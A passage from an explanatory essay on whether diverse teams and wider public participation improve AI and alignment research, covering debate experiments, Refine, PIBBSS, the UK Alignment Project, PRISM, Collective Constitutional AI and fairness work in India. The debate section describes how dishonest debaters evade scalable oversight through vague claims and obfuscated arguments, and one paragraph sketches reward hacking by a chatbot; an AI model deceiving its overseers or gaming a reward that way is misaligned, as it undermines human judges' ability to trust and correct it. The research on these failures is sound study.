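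*The Role of Context in Work Team Diversity Research* (Joshi and Roh, 2009), a meta-analysis of 8,757 teams in 39 studies, found that very small average effects of diversity doubled or tripled once it took industry, occupation and type of team into account. According to Wallrich and colleagues' summary, gender and ethnic diversity had more negative effects where one group dominated the workforce. If this holds for AI, where most researchers are still men, the first women or minority researchers on a team may face the most friction, and their teams' results would be a poor guide to how mixed teams would do in a more balanced field. However, Wallrich and colleagues warn that earlier meta-analyses tested many conditions on few studies, so a large share of such findings may be false. Even if tripled, effects of 0.03 or 0.04 would be only about 0.1.

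Wallrich and colleagues point out that these findings do not affect the moral case for equal opportunities. However, they conclude that promising widespread performance gains is not intellectually honest and could backfire when the gains fail to appear.

### Advice for science teams

The National Academies have reviewed the evidence on science teams twice. Their 2025 committee reports that medium-sized and large studies of science teams are scarce, so much of its advice comes from research on other kinds of teams. It says this is because few funders pay for such studies and it is difficult to recruit a whole team and follow it long enough to see it change. Scientists are also busy, and some doubt that interviews and surveys are valid methods. The committee warns that science teams have unusual features that may limit how well findings from other teams apply to them.

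The first review, *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015), recommended that leaders first list the knowledge and skills a project requires, then look for members whose differences match that list. For a study of whether a chatbot manipulates lonely users, the list might include experience with conversation data, clinical knowledge of loneliness and familiarity with the law on consent. It would give no reason to add a geologist, even if she made the team more diverse. This approach fits the pooled results better than making teams as varied as possible, since the effect of diversity is tiny on average and varies mainly with the kind of difference and the outcome.

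According to a later National Academies report, the same review recommended that funders require applicants proposing interdisciplinary research to explain how their team will integrate its disciplines' perspectives and methods throughout the project. An applicant who includes an ethicist in the budget would also have to explain how the ethicist will work with the engineers. She might write that the ethicist will help define manipulation before the engineers collect data, and that the team will revise the definition together after the first hundred conversations.

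The 2025 committee also recommends that new teams develop a shared language, write a charter that sets out how they will work, and meet regularly during the project to discuss what has gone well or badly. It stresses that members need to know who knows what, which psychologists call a transactive memory system. An engineer who doesn't know what the team's anthropologist studies will not think to ask her why users in Lagos answer a survey question differently. The committee says only that these practices could improve science teams if leaders adapt them to the circumstances, and it calls for studies that measure teams before and after training to test this.

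## What happened when alignment projects brought in other disciplines

The National Academies' first review advised team leaders to list the knowledge a project needs and then look for people who have it. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher, did much the same for AI alignment while at OpenAI. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), they argued that the field lacked people who could run careful experiments on human judgment.

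Their argument starts from how developers teach an AI system what people value. Developers ask people many questions, such as which of two actions is better, and train the system on the replies. If people always replied accurately, only the machine learning could go wrong. But people have biases, lack knowledge and run out of time, and small changes in a question can change their answers. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), a summary of the paper, gives the example that people may judge an action differently if the question includes the word "morally". Developers therefore need to know when people judge well, and Irving and Askell thought developers could learn this only through experiments with people.

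### Testing human judges

Irving and Askell focused on a training method called debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. Suppose one system recommends a holiday in Bali and the other objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The first replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller may not have thought of either point, but she can follow both, so she may decide better than she would have alone.

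This works only if honest arguments tend to win, which depends on the judge. Irving and Askell expected debate to make good judges better and poor judges worse. They mention that majority votes behave similarly. If 11 judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. That falls to about 25% if each judge is right only 40% of the time.

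No AI system could hold a realistic debate in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. A psychologist could run such an experiment without knowing any machine learning, but it would be hard to design. The experimenters have to know the right answer while the judge doesn't, the wrong answer has to be plausible, and the debaters' tone of voice must not reveal which one is lying.

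Informal trials showed how easily such an experiment can mislead. In one game, an honest player and a liar saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, while the judge saw only the rectangles they drew on it to support their claims. At the end, each player could reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller areas. But the judge could also have asked both players to list as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which is hard for a person inventing them. An AI system might do it instantly, so Irving and Askell did not trust the result from human players to carry over.

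In another trial, OpenAI staff debated a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater could not tell what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake. In a second debate, on quantum computers, the judge could ask questions throughout, and both the judge and several people who read the transcript identified the honest debater. Irving and Askell offer the transcript only as an illustration, but the first debate failed because of a human misunderstanding, not a machine learning problem.

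### Debates since 2019

OpenAI announced that it would hire social scientists, and some of its researchers helped organize a workshop at Stanford. A team at the company then ran more debates between people, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020). Dishonest debaters could escape refutation by making vague claims and choosing a meaning later. The team responded with a form of cross-examination that committed debaters to one meaning before the argument moved on.

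Barnes described a harder problem later that year, in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can build a long argument in which every step looks plausible, so that the honest debater knows it contains a mistake but cannot find it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Irving and two colleagues proposed a new form of debate to avoid this problem, so the human experiments did influence later technical work.

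Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested judges on difficult questions about texts that the judges had not read in full (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 2022). They gave the judges one written argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, but short extracts from the text did.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had more success with longer debates between people. Their judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. A year later, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time,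 compared with 60% without a debate.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) came closer to Irving and Askell's concern with bias. In the study, people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. Debates between AI systems improved their accuracy by about 10% more than a single AI adviser did, with larger gains for people with mainstream beliefs.

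These results depended on methods that are routine in social science. Without the single adviser for comparison, nobody could tell how much of the 84% was due to debate. Rahman and colleagues had to ask people about their beliefs beforehand to see that debate helped some more than others. However, many of the researchers who ran debate experiments came from machine learning or language processing and had taken up these methods themselves. Their work supports Irving and Askell's claim that alignment needs experiments on people. It is weaker evidence that the field needs social scientists to run them, since nobody has compared these experiments with ones that psychologists designed for the same purpose.

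The studies also had to use questions with known answers so that researchers could score the judges. Irving and Askell ultimately wanted to use debate for questions without known answers, including disputes about values.

### Refine

In 2022, Adam Shimi ran a programme called Refine at the AI company Conjecture to help newcomers develop research agendas radically different from the existing ones in conceptual alignment. Conceptual alignment is work on what the alignment problem is and what would count as solving it. Unlike Irving and Askell, who could name the skills they wanted, Shimi was looking for ideas that nobody could specify in advance.

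Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* argues that newcomers do not need a background in machine learning, because they can learn the relevant parts and work on approaches that do not depend on current methods. It describes getting feedback as the greater difficulty, since newcomers usually know nobody in the field.

Shimi reported in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) that none of Refine's five participants succeeded by his own standard. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established ones. One was still developing an idea, one had found an opportunity to help the field grow, and one felt unready to work on alignment directly.

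The participants wrote about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. *Refine*, a page by Ruby and Bagiński, lists several, including a proposal to approach AI safety as engineers approach other safety problems. All five participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers also told Shimi that the participants had come to understand the problem deeply.

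Shimi blamed the lack of radical ideas partly on recruitment. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, a related community interested in reasoning well, and the applicants were alike in many ways. He wrote that there was no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist that way. Refine recruited hardly any outsiders, so it was a poor test of whether they bring new ideas.

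Shimi also gave his verdict only weeks after the programme ended, which is very early to judge a new research agenda. But Conjecture did not plan another cohort. Shimi had come to doubt the programme's goal, since training people to find new approaches leaves somebody else to answer the hard question of what would solve alignment.

### PIBBSS

A larger programme, Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), began the same year. It pairs researchers from fields that study complex or intelligent behaviour with mentors who work on alignment. The organisers hope, for example, that a biologist's knowledge of how organisms pursue goals will help explain how an AI system might pursue them.

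The first PIBBSS fellowship lasted 12 weeks and had 20 fellows and 14 mentors, according to the organisers' retrospective. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and the study of complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, and three from biology. One was a chemist, and only about three came from the social sciences, two of them economists. The organisers said they had done badly at attracting people from fields such as law, political theory and sociology, and called this a missed opportunity.

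Shimi noticed the same gap at PIBBSS and thought every training programme he knew of shared it. PIBBSS did reach biologists and physicists, so advertising in the wrong places cannot be the whole explanation. Incentives may be part of it. The organisers wanted fellows to share unfinished ideas quickly in forum posts, while universities rewarded papers. A political theorist hoping for a permanent job has little reason to spend a summer writing posts that hiring committees will not read.

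The organisers judged that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research, but that too little of this work was in a form others could read. They also thought the programme had made a real difference to 12 fellows, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk beforehand. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, eight said that mentoring was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative. If the four mentors who didn't answer all disagreed, the share would fall from 80% to 57%.

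PIBBSS reported that by its third fellowship, in 2024, the fellows were more senior and their research was closer to publication. One fellow, Matthew Clarke, had moved from biomedical research to studying sparse autoencoders, tools that try to break a neural network's internal activity into separate, meaningful features. He found that certain features tend to occur together, contrary to the simple assumption that they are independent. Six of eight mentors rated their projects' outcomes 7 out of 10 or higher.

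In a funding appeal, the PIBBSS organisers describe two outcomes that are easier to trace to a particular discipline. One is a paper on tort law, the law under which people sue for harm, that law professor Gabriel Weil began during the 2023 fellowship. Nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe that kills everyone, so Weil suggested that courts award extra damages in smaller cases where an AI system could easily have done far worse. An engineer would probably not have found this solution without a lawyer's help.

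The other came from Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and his colleagues, who applied computational mechanics to language models. This theory from physics describes what an observer has to remember about the past to predict the future. It predicts a specific geometric pattern for an observer's changing beliefs, and the researchers found that pattern inside small networks trained to predict sequences. Shai later founded a research organization, Simplex, and PIBBSS held a hackathon on the theory in 2024. Without the physics, the project would have had no prediction to check, so it passes the test of integration.

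PIBBSS has grown since 2022. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, once recommended a $239,000 grant for the fellowship. In April 2025 it recommended $1,686,290, about seven times as much (Good Ventures, *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*, 2025). The organization has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but the fellowship keeps the old name. According to the 2026 call for a new cohort in Cape Town, the fellowship has more than 73 alumni. The call invites applications from political theory, linguistics, media studies and the humanities, so the organisers are still trying to reach the people they missed in 2022.

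### The Alignment Project

Governments and companies now pay for this kind of work on a larger scale. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body where Irving became chief scientist, launched a fund for alignment research with over £15 million, according to its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

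The first grants followed on 20 February 2026, when the UK government announced 60 projects in eight countries (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The UK AI Security Institute puts the first round at over £27 million, or roughly £450,000 per project. The government's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, offers grants of typically £50,000 to £1 million, along with computing resources.

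OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the project's funding. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also among the backers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. These companies are therefore helping to pay for research that may criticize their products. OpenAI says its money does not influence which projects receive grants, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

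Business Today lists economics, game theory, cognitive science, cryptography and computational complexity among the fields in the portfolio. These go beyond machine learning, but most rely heavily on mathematics, and two are largely branches of computer science. As in the 2022 PIBBSS intake, the disciplines furthest from engineering are the least represented.

The fund also decides in advance which problems it will support. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* requires a project to aim either to stop AI systems from endangering collective security, even if they try to, or to design systems that don't try. A cryptographer can propose a new solution to the first problem, but a sociologist who thinks the greater danger comes from what employers do with perfectly obedient systems would probably have to apply elsewhere. Grants this specific leave outsiders less room to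 identify new problems.

The first grants were less than eight months old in early October 2026. Even if a project published quickly, other researchers would not have had time to repeat its results or build on them.

### Success without a comparison group

Neither Refine nor PIBBSS had a narrower team to compare with, which is the first item on the checklist for judging whether broadening improved research. If PIBBSS had spent the same money on 20 recent machine learning graduates, perhaps 12 would have made interesting progress, or perhaps only three. Without knowing that number, we cannot tell whether PIBBSS's 6 to 10 is a good result.

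PIBBSS also selects capable people, often with doctorates or university posts. Their ability may explain why some of them later find jobs at AI companies or publish papers just as well as their background does. Participants were not chosen at random, and the people who judged the research generally knew who had done it.

Most of what we know about these programmes comes from the people who ran them. One of the most detailed accounts of PIBBSS's research is a fundraising appeal, so the organisers had good reason to choose their best examples. Outsiders also have few ways to check how fellows and projects were chosen. A critic on the forum LessWrong urged PIBBSS to publish its selection process and invite comments. Another user, clem acs, agreed and added that PIBBSS did not do this very well.

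The admissions of failure deserve more trust than the claims of success, because organisers who want another grant gain little by exaggerating their failures. Two clear examples are Shimi's score of zero out of five and the PIBBSS organisers' statement that their fellows produced too little that others could read.

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, brought computer scientists together with philosophers, lawyers and social theorists at two workshops in 2016. According to *Silo Busting in AI Research* (Davey, 2016), he suspected that the most valuable results of the first would be hard to quantify, because participants had mainly opened their minds to each other's concerns. He may be right, but his impression is weak evidence of a benefit, since an organiser could say the same about a workshop that achieved nothing.

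Weil's paper uses legal knowledge, and anyone can read it and decide whether the idea is sound. One good example is enough to show that outsiders can contribute to alignment research, but not how often they succeed or whether the same money would have achieved more elsewhere.

### How much should newcomers learn first?

Some people in the field think newcomers without technical training repeat known mistakes. For example, an economist might suggest rewarding a chatbot whenever it admits an error. An alignment researcher would recognize that this invites reward hacking, since the chatbot could learn to make more errors in order to admit them.

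In the first PIBBSS fellowship, about five fellows tried to apply ideas from other sciences to the training or inner workings of current AI systems. The organisers report that success in this group correlated strongly with how much the fellows already knew about machine learning, and concluded that future fellows on such projects should have more experience with it.

However, the correlation rests on only five projects. If two of the five fellows knew machine learning well and two projects succeeded, both successes would belong to those two fellows one time in ten by chance alone. The organisers also judged success themselves, guided by the mentors' views, and mentors may find it easier to see progress when a fellow uses familiar terms.

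Shimi's experience with Refine supports the same conclusion. Before the program, he wrote that newcomers could pick up the machine learning they needed. Afterwards, he thought they should start by surveying the state of the art and try to find as many flaws as possible in existing alignment ideas. He expected this to save their mentors much of the effort of translating between different ways of thinking.

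The opposing view is that this training removes the difference that made newcomers worth recruiting. Experts in a young field are wrong about some things, and someone who has never read their work hasn't absorbed their mistakes. A newcomer who spends six weeks reading what alignment researchers have chosen also learns which questions those researchers consider important.

There is limited evidence on whether alignment training leads people from other disciplines to adopt the field's usual methods. Refine's participants finished with a good understanding of alignment and no radically new agendas, but they came from a uniform pool of applicants, so their approaches may have been similar from the start. In 2024, PIBBSS fellows worked more on current AI systems than the previous year's fellows had, and the organisers planned a better balance of technical and theoretical work for the next cohort.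 Contact with the field may have drawn the fellows towards its usual methods, or the organisers may have chosen people who already wanted to use them. Neither programme measured how its participants approached problems before and after the training.

The formula for correlated errors shows why both sides could be right. In the earlier example, a philosopher whose errors were unrelated to the engineers' but had five times the variance was exactly as useful to the group as a fifth engineer. The group therefore gains nothing if she trains until she is as accurate as the engineers and shares their errors to the same degree. But if she stops halfway, when her error variance is twice theirs and her errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with theirs, the variance of the group's average error falls from 0.60 to 0.57 times that of a single engineer. Some training helps as long as the reduction in her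 own errors outweighs the increase in the errors she shares with the engineers.

How much training is worthwhile also depends on the work. Irving and Askell designed their experiments so that social scientists could run them without any machine learning. In the first PIBBSS cohort, about 11 fellows worked on general theories of agency, complex systems and minds. They shared much of their vocabulary with their mentors, and about half of these projects gained momentum. Someone who wants to change how engineers train a model needs to know more about their current methods.

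Another option is to divide the knowledge between two people. PIBBSS now pairs senior theorists with experienced machine learning engineers, so a mathematician can test an idea on a real network without spending a year learning to program one. The engineer can warn her about known mistakes, and she has less need to adopt the engineer's way of thinking. Pairing costs a second salary, though, and the mathematician still has to explain her idea well enough for the engineer to build the right experiment.

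## What changed when people from more cultures took part in AI research

The alignment programmes that recruited biologists and philosophers gave each of them a research project. People invited for their cultural background have usually had a much smaller role. Most rate a chatbot's answers, some propose rules for it, a few help build it, and very few choose what to research.

It matters how much participants can decide. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein classed consultation as a form of tokenism when the people consulted cannot make anyone act on what they say.

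### Rating chatbots' answers

Training can pass raters' values on to a chatbot. At a workshop described in the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that the mathematics behind concerns about reward hacking also supports broader participation. A system that pursues an incomplete measure of what people want tends to sacrifice whatever the measure leaves out.

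*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* was an early large attempt to widen the group of raters. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked each to hold six conversations with language models: two on any topic, two about the participant's own values, and two about something that people in their community disagree about. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

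The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among participants from the United States, a Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. The ranking also depended on the subject of the conversation. A small model called Zephyr did well in conversations about controversies and poorly in open ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

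These shifts are weaker evidence of cultural differences than they seem. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 people from the whole sample, the groups' ratings barely distinguished the top ten models from one another. More than 40% of the participants came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and fewer than 900 came from all other regions combined. Chance therefore affects the regional rankings a good deal. The examples above are also among the largest of many shifts, which makes them more likely to be partly due to chance.

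In a second experiment, Kirk and colleagues let random groups from their American and British samples pick a favourite model, then checked how much other people liked it. In the American sample, all-male groups tended to choose models that suited everyone else less well. Groups of 100 White people chose models that served the population as a whole at least as well as the choices of representative groups did, but non-White participants were worse off, so an average rating can hide a loss to a minority. No model pleased everyone. Even the most popular one had only a 45% chance of coming first when an American participant compared it with three others.

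This experiment concerns demographic groups within a country, so it provides little evidence about cultural traditions. The full sample also leaned towards White, Western and educated people, and everyone in it spoke English. Kirk and colleagues admit that participation "remains thin", because the people who rate chatbots rarely share in the profits. Participants could describe how an AI system should behave, but could not decide what any company did with their descriptions.

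### Who writes the options

Raters can only choose among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If every answer they see is secular, their ratings cannot reveal that difference.

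To find out how common this problem is, they surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests in a local language and chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. The values varied along two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression.

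People in every country had widely different preferences, but nearly all the English answers from 21 models leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. That range included only 41% of the participants' preferences. When a model produced four answers to the same request in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, on average. Asking for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

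This finding limits what PRISM can show, since people from 75 countries were rating answers that mostly leaned the same way. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tried four common methods of adapting a model and found that all four did poorly at learning the missing preferences from PRISM's answers. Recruiting more raters would not have helped. The researchers built a new dataset, Community Alignment, from the more varied answers, which now contains 233,319 comparisons.

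The newest dataset has a much wider reach, but the people whose answers it uses had no contact with the project. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) started with the answers that 2,000 people in 20 countries had given to an international values survey. Language models turned each person's answers into imaginary requests to a chatbot, each with one reply that the person would supposedly prefer and one they would not.

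| Dataset | People | Countries | Size | What the people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 (by birth) | 68,371 rated answers | Talked to models and rated them |
| Community Alignment | about 3,500 | 5 | 233,319 comparisons | Chose among varied answers, often with reasons |
| PLURAL | 2,000 | 20 | about 500,000 comparisons | Answered a values survey years earlier |

The figure for PLURAL seems high, because the method as described (five requests for each of 41 groups of questions) would produce 410,000 comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues also criticize Community Alignment for covering only three non-Western countries, although only two of its five countries, Brazil and India, appear to be non-Western.

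Training on PLURAL moved models closer to the cultural profiles of five countries, as measured by a separate survey of managers. It reduced average error by up to 27.7% compared with the alternatives. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the resulting answers more typical of their countries. But the recruitment platform had too few people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, so nobody there checked the models meant to reflect their values. A survey can include people who never do online work, but recruiting evaluators online gives them no chance to object when a model misrepresents their values.

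The evaluation also risks treating one person as the voice of a culture. The evaluators had to say which answer was more typical of values commonly held in their country, and an answer can seem typical because it repeats a stereotype. Agarwal and colleagues say they asked about typical values because a small panel cannot represent a nation's personal preferences. They also started from 100 separate people per country and found that the differences among them remained after the conversion, but they then trained a single model for each country. The Meta survey found people with traditional preferences and people with secular ones in all five countries, which suggests that such a model would fit many people badly.

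### Proposing rules

People who propose rules have more influence than raters, because they can raise issues that no developer asked about. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a "constitution", a written list of principles. A model compares possible answers with these principles, and training rewards the answers that fit better. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let members of the public write such a list.

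Researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, who used an online platform to propose statements about how a chatbot should behave and to vote on other people's. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates and entries they considered offensive, irrelevant or unclear, 275 statements remained.

Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups based on their votes. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of the first group that agreed by the share of the second. If 90% of both groups agreed, the score was 0.81. If everyone in one group agreed but only half of the other did, it was 0.5. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. The resulting cutoff was a score of about 0.72.

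About half of the ideas in the public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped. The public put more weight on objectivity and on showing all sides of an issue, and asked for answers that are easy to understand and suit people with disabilities. Most of the public's principles described behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's focused more on behaviour to avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one of which came from the public. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, and it improved comparatively more on disability. The two models did equally well in mathematics and general knowledge. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer.

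Some of the results are harder to interpret. Human raters saw a barely significant difference between the models on one measure, but Huang and colleagues call it harmlessness in the text and harmfulness in the table, so we cannot tell which model the raters thought was safer. The public's model also scored two to three percentage points lower on matching the opinions of every American political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined more political questions, which would mean that people who ask for an impartial chatbot may get one that does not share their opinions.

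It is also uncertain how much of the reduction in bias came from the public's ideas, because the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, and the two constitutions differed in style as well as origin. For instance, the public's had no repetition, whereas Anthropic's used the word "harmless" six times. The researchers also did not directly measure whether the models followed their principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle.

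Every participant lived in the United States, so the experiment cannot show what rules people in other countries would write or how those rules would change a model. Nor could the researchers compare racial groups, because the survey company did not track race. The experiment does show that a developer can train a working model on rules from ordinary people without an obvious loss of ability. To study the effect of culture, researchers would have to repeat the process in several countries and train a model on each set of rules. Huang and colleagues advise giving participants more time and explanation in places where few people have used such systems.

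*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly addresses this, since a large group can block a statement by rejecting it. But it protects only groups the software detects. Suppose a religious minority makes up 14% of each of two opinion groups and unanimously rejects a rule that everyone else accepts. The score is 0.86 × 0.86, or about 0.74, and the rule passes.

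The method also avoids conflict by discarding the statements that divide people. If half the participants want a chatbot to defend free speech at any cost and half want it to remove insults to religion, neither rule will pass, and the developer will have to decide what the chatbot does. Huang and colleagues left the model to settle conflicts even among the rules that passed. They cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's reply to such disagreement, that people may accept a result they dislike if the procedure was fair. This is the legitimacy argument again, and it requires the people who lose to regard the procedure as fair.

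In its 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic reported adding a principle on disability rights that came from this research. The participants therefore had some influence on a product used by millions of people, but Anthropic had no obligation to adopt their other ideas.

Another objection is that participation at this stage comes too late. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text and later adjust its behaviour using ratings or rules, a step called fine-tuning. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society reports that Nathan Lambert stressed how uncertain the effects of fine-tuning still are. Fine-tuning may leave in place biases the model acquired from the text.

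One reply is that fine-tuning causes part of the problem. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) cites studies in which models expressed a narrower range of ideas after fine-tuning. The Meta study also suggests that models have learned about traditional values but rarely express them unless asked, and fine-tuning can change that. But fine-tuning is a poor way to add knowledge that was missing from the original training text, and a few thousand ratings cannot replace the missing records of a community whose members are mostly offline.

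### Building the system

Members of a development team can affect a system much earlier, by choosing its data, interpreting its errors and changing its design. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 people from four projects at a large software company in Brazil and Portugal. The projects included a sign language translator and a facial recognition system for a cosmetics company.

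From these interviews, the researchers derived six roles that diversity plays in dealing with bias:

- bringing in perspectives that help to identify bias
- encouraging empathy with the people a system may affect
- addressing systemic discrimination
- making decisions more inclusive and fair
- combining different expertise to solve complex problems of bias
- acting as a continuing safeguard throughout development

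The most useful accounts describe a specific change. One participant said that a deaf colleague's presence led the team to reconsider its design and stop treating accessibility as a secondary concern. Another described revising a dataset to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches of skin. In such cases, a person's experience might have helped the team notice a problem.

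In other statements, the participants were making predictions about teams, not describing their experience. One person said that an entirely White team might have nobody with the sensitivity to notice racial bias. This may be true, but the study did not count the biases each team found or compare the teams with less varied ones. Cowgill and colleagues, who did measure bias, found no evidence that programs written by women or members of minorities were less biased.

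The participants also had reasons to give a favourable account, since they knew the study was about reducing bias and were not anonymous to the interviewers. De Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledge that this may have encouraged socially acceptable answers. None of the participants reported friction caused by diversity, although other studies of software teams have found it. The researchers asked some participants to review the study's interpretations. This can correct misunderstandings, but it cannot show whether the teams' products were fairer.

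The published interview times are inconsistent. The researchers say that interviews lasted between 23 and 42 minutes and produced 4 hours and 49 minutes of audio. Even if three of the 25 people answered in writing, 22 interviews of at least 23 minutes would last more than eight hours. The study also provides little evidence about cultural traditions, since it recorded ethnicity, disability and other personal characteristics, and 20 of the 25 participants were White.

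### Asking what fairness means in India

Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) found in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* that research on fairness in AI had paid little attention to most of the world. Only one of the 138 papers they examined from the 2019 and 2020 meetings of a leading conference on the subject dealt substantially with a non-Western country. They interviewed 36 researchers, activists, lawyers and other experts who worked with marginalized communities in India, and studied how Indian organizations were using AI.

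Several assumptions that seemed safe in Western research failed there:

| Assumption in Western research | What the study found in India |
|---|---|
| A dataset covers the population | Half the population had no internet access, mainly women, rural people and Indigenous communities |
| Each account or phone belongs to one person | Women often borrow phones, and people change numbers frequently |
| Race and gender are the main divisions to check | Caste and religion are also central, and surnames can reveal both |
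| A postcode indicates a fairly uniform area | Slums and expensive houses often share a postcode |
| American legal ideas of equal opportunity define fairness | The constitution provides for quotas for disadvantaged groups |
| People can complain when a system harms them | Channels for complaints were often missing or ignored |

These differences can make a standard remedy useless or even harmful. Police in eight Indian states used a facial recognition service built by retraining a Western system on photographs of Indian film stars, who tend to have unusually light skin and conventionally attractive faces. Apps that map dangerous areas relied on reports from middle-class users, who tended to mark Dalit and Muslim neighbourhoods as unsafe. (Dalits are the people whom the caste system treats as lowest.) Adding more data from the same users would have made the maps more detailed without making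 them fairer.

Sambasivan and colleagues therefore warn that adjusting a model for India can be "window dressing" if the affected communities don't help identify problems and design systems. They worked at Google, and three of the five were Indian. The first author had worked with marginalized communities for nearly 15 years, which probably helped her find experts and ask them the right questions. Their study is good evidence that people who know a place can identify problems that a field has missed. An American team might have found the same problems by interviewing the same 36 experts, but hardly anyone had tried.

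The study also shows why an Indian researcher cannot be assumed to represent all Indians. All five researchers describe themselves as privileged by class or caste, and the experts they interviewed said that most Indian AI engineers are too. The experts worked closely with poor and low-caste communities, but many members of those communities could not have been interviewed in the same way, because the interviews were in English, which only about 10% of Indians understand, according to the paper. The researchers recommend lasting partnerships in which communities help to identify problems and say what fairness requires.

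Research partners can still have conflicting interests. Some Indian cities gave Dalit sanitation workers trackers with microphones, cameras and GPS. The trackers gave supervisors, often from dominant castes, more control, and some women avoided using the toilet for fear that the camera would record them. A worker and her supervisor cannot each have their own rules for the same tracker, so personalizing AI systems to each person's values, a popular response to cultural disagreement, would not resolve this conflict. It could work for a chatbot that gives advice about grief. With the tracker, somebody has to decide whether it records the worker, and consulting both people does not settle whose answer should count.

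Later researchers addressed some of the gaps. In *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (2022), Bhatt and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on the 2021 study, examined language models for stereotypes about Indian regions and religions. *Casteist but Not Racist?* (2023), by Khandelwal and colleagues, found that most of the language models they tested had a stronger bias towards Indian stereotypes about caste and religion than towards Western stereotypes about race and gender. Casper and colleagues use the Indian research to argue that AI researchers are likely to overlook similar problems in other non-Western countries. But researchers have adopted this work unevenly, and at least some of Chen and colleagues' tests for social bias were still based on American hiring.

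### Starting from Indigenous traditions

In the Indian study, researchers at a technology company chose the research question. Indigenous participants had more control over the subject of the *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), edited by Jason Edward Lewis. The paper grew out of two workshops in Hawaii in 2019, where a mostly Indigenous group of scholars, artists and engineers from Australia, New Zealand, North America and the Pacific discussed what AI would be like if it started from their communities' concerns.

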